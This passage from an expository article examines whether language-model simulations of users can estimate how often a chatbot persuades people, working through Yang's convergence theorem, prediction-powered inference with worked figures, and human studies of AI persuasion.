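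Any test that asks what simulated users would do after a conversation depends on how the model links belief to action. When Li and Ji weakened or reversed the persuasive content of three interventions, simulated beliefs generally followed the change, but simulated actions changed in no consistent direction. Telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes reduced the error in simulated action by 2 points for one intervention, made almost no difference for another, and increased the error by 8 points for the third. A model asked how many users would act on a chatbot's advice may therefore mostly repeat its estimate of how many would agree with that advice.

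The study covers only climate messages, and all three models were small and are now old. Newer models might do better, as GPT-5.2 did with headline labels. But Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship between realism and accurate effects in two further experiments, with 20,785 people in total.

Hullman and colleagues explain why no check of this kind can guarantee accurate effects. They draw on Ludwig and colleagues, who showed that a model can safely replace people if it has not seen the test materials in training and its errors do not change the averages that define the quantity of interest. Confirming the second condition would require the human result that the simulation was supposed to replace. Even small errors break this condition if they are larger for one group or one version of the message than for another. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, a model labelled data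 with 90% accuracy, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### What a convergence theorem assumes

One attempt to supply a guarantee is mathematical. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, argues that a well-calibrated language model can predict average human responses about as well as any method could. The paper is a preprint without peer review. Its central result is that, as a model's training data grow, its average answer in an experimental condition k approaches

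μₖ + εₖ

where μₖ is the true human average and εₖ is a "representation bias", the error that remains because no version of the model can reproduce the human distribution exactly. More training data do not remove εₖ, and neither do more simulated users.

Evaluators usually want the difference between a condition with the chatbot (1) and one without it (0). Subtracting the two averages gives

simulated effect → (μ₁ − μ₀) + (ε₁ − ε₀)

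Suppose people's average agreement with a claim is 45 without the chatbot and 50 with it. If the simulation's bias adds 2 points in the first condition and 12 in the second, the simulated effect is 15 points instead of 5. The theorem does not rule out this threefold exaggeration. It guarantees an accurate effect only if the bias is negligible or equal in both conditions, and the experiments on people and simulations give reason to doubt that.

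The assumptions are also hard to meet. Yang assumes that the training data are independent samples representing the population of interest, so that the model learns how those people respond in each condition. But the text used to train a language model is not a random sample of people answering an evaluator's questions, and it can hardly include conversations with an unreleased chatbot. Developers also train the model further to be a helpful assistant, which may move its answers further from the distribution of human answers.

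Yang says the result requires calibration against human data, and he excludes safety-critical applications and new kinds of experiment with no counterpart in the training data. A test of whether a new chatbot manipulates people is likely to fall under both exclusions.

### Adjusting a rate with 400 people

Other methods, such as prediction-powered inference, don't assume that the simulator is accurate. Prediction-powered inference combines many simulated responses with a smaller number of human ones. Hullman and colleagues recommend this kind of correction over realism checks when researchers want to confirm an effect.

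Suppose a chatbot persuades 40% of 10,000 simulated users. The developer then recruits 400 people at random from the population that the simulated users are meant to represent, and the chatbot persuades 24% of them. The developer also simulates those same 400 people, and the chatbot persuades 41% of their simulated counterparts. On these 400, the simulator exaggerated the rate by 17 points, so the corrected rate for the population is

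40% − (41% − 24%) = 23%

The general formula is

corrected rate = H − λ × (S₄₀₀ − S)

Here H is the rate among the 400 people, S₄₀₀ is the rate among their simulated counterparts, S is the rate among the 10,000 simulated users, and λ is a weight. With λ = 1, the formula again gives 24% − (41% − 40%) = 23%. The simulator contributes only the one-point reduction, because these 400 people seem slightly easier to persuade than average. Its 17-point exaggeration is in both S₄₀₀ and S, so it cancels out.

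The corrected rate is right on average however badly the simulator exaggerates. It isn't necessarily more precise than the human rate, though. That depends on the person-level correlation, which is high if the people whom the chatbot persuades are also the ones whose simulated counterparts it persuades. With a correlation of 0.1 and λ = 1, the standard error is approximately

√[(0.24 × 0.76 + 0.41 × 0.59 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.427 × 0.492)/400] ≈ 3.1 points

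where 0.427 and 0.492 are the standard deviations of the human and simulated outcomes. The 400 people alone would give a standard error of 2.1 points. Adding 10,000 simulated users has made the estimate worse, because the simulated outcomes are mostly noise.

The best λ avoids this. It is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the human standard deviation to the simulated one, here 0.1 × 0.427/0.492 ≈ 0.09. The corrected rate is then 23.9%, almost the same as the human rate, and the variance falls by the square of the correlation, or 1%. The next table shows the effect of higher correlations, ignoring the small uncertainty from the 10,000 simulated users.

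| Person-level correlation | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 points | 2.1 points | 404 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points | 440 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 points | 1.8 points | 533 |
| 0.67 | 1.9 points | 1.6 points | 733 |

The last row is the best possible case for these rates. Even if the chatbot persuaded the simulated counterpart of every real person it persuaded, it would also persuade the counterparts of another 17% of people, who were not persuaded themselves. This limits the correlation to 0.67.

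A correlation of 0.1 is realistic for decisions about money. Within each economic game, Park and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.11 between people's choices and those of their survey and interview simulations, and 0.04 for demographic simulations. Even if a simulator predicted people's choices as well as their own earlier choices do, a correlation of 0.44, an estimate from 400 people would be only about as precise as one from 496 people without the simulator.

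Published gains are in this range. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones and got at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues expect better models and methods to help, but part of the limit comes from how hard people's answers are for any method to predict.

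They also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the simulator's bias still needs the simulator. Estimating a susceptibility rate usually doesn't require it. The 400 people already give an estimate with a margin of error of about 4 points, and the simulated users barely improve it. A 14% gain could still be worthwhile in a large and expensive study, since simulated responses cost little.

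For rare harms, 400 people are far too few. If a chatbot harms one user in 1,000, there is a 67% chance that a sample of 400 includes no harmed user. The developer would then have no human cases of the harm to check the simulator's predictions against.

The correction also applies only to the population and chatbot it came from. If the 400 participants are psychology students, the method gives a rate for psychology students, unless the developer can reweight them to match the chatbot's users. The simulator must not have learned from these participants' answers, or it would look more accurate than it is.

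Reusing the correction for a new chatbot requires the same assumption as a shrinkage factor. Suppose the next version persuades 55% of simulated users. Subtracting the same 17 points gives 38%, while multiplying by the first chatbot's ratio of human to simulated rates (24/41) gives 32%. Both methods reproduce the first chatbot's human rate exactly, and only new human data could show which, if either, is right for the second.

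### Human rates vary as well

A defender of simulation could object that human experiments don't produce one true rate either, because people's reactions depend on the setting. A simulated rate that differs from the rate in one human study might match the rate in another.

Human results vary a lot. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a language model tried to persuade them. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points further than a control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points further than the message did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training moved people 8.6 and 11.8 points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 2.3 points further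 than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

Comparisons between language models and human persuaders vary too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven such studies, with 17,422 participants. On average there was almost no difference (effect size 0.02), but chance would not explain about 76% of the variation between the results. The choice of model, the format of the conversation and the topic together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. That figure is fragile, because it comes from only 12 results and none of the three factors was significant by itself.

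A susceptibility rate does need a description of its setting, and no single human study can supply the correct rate for all uses of a chatbot, but that doesn't make simulated rates more trustworthy. The differences Hackenburg and colleagues found were real differences in how persuasive the systems and formats were. A conversation persuaded people more than a written message did, and a developer can measure whichever one its users will encounter. But when two simulators disagree about the same conversation with the same kind of person, at least one of them is wrong.

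GPT-4o's average effect on opinion in those experiments varied by a factor of about two, from a written message to a conversation with the more persuasive version. By comparison, the best prompts in Park and colleagues' experiments exaggerated the clear effects by factors of two to seven while the setting stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the first range is in points of opinion and the second is in effect sizes. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only in Britain, and Hölbling and colleagues' studies mostly recruited in English-speaking countries, so neither can show how much further human rates would vary around the world.

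A corrected rate reflects the conditions under which the human data were collected, including how long after the conversation researchers measured opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Suppose a conversation shifts opinions by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and an evaluator counts shifts of at least 20 points. The susceptibility rate is then 31% immediately afterwards. If the average shift has fallen to 4 points a month later and the spread is unchanged, the rate is 21%. A developer who corrects a simulation with answers given right after the conversation estimates the immediate rate, even if the decision to release the chatbot depends on the later one.
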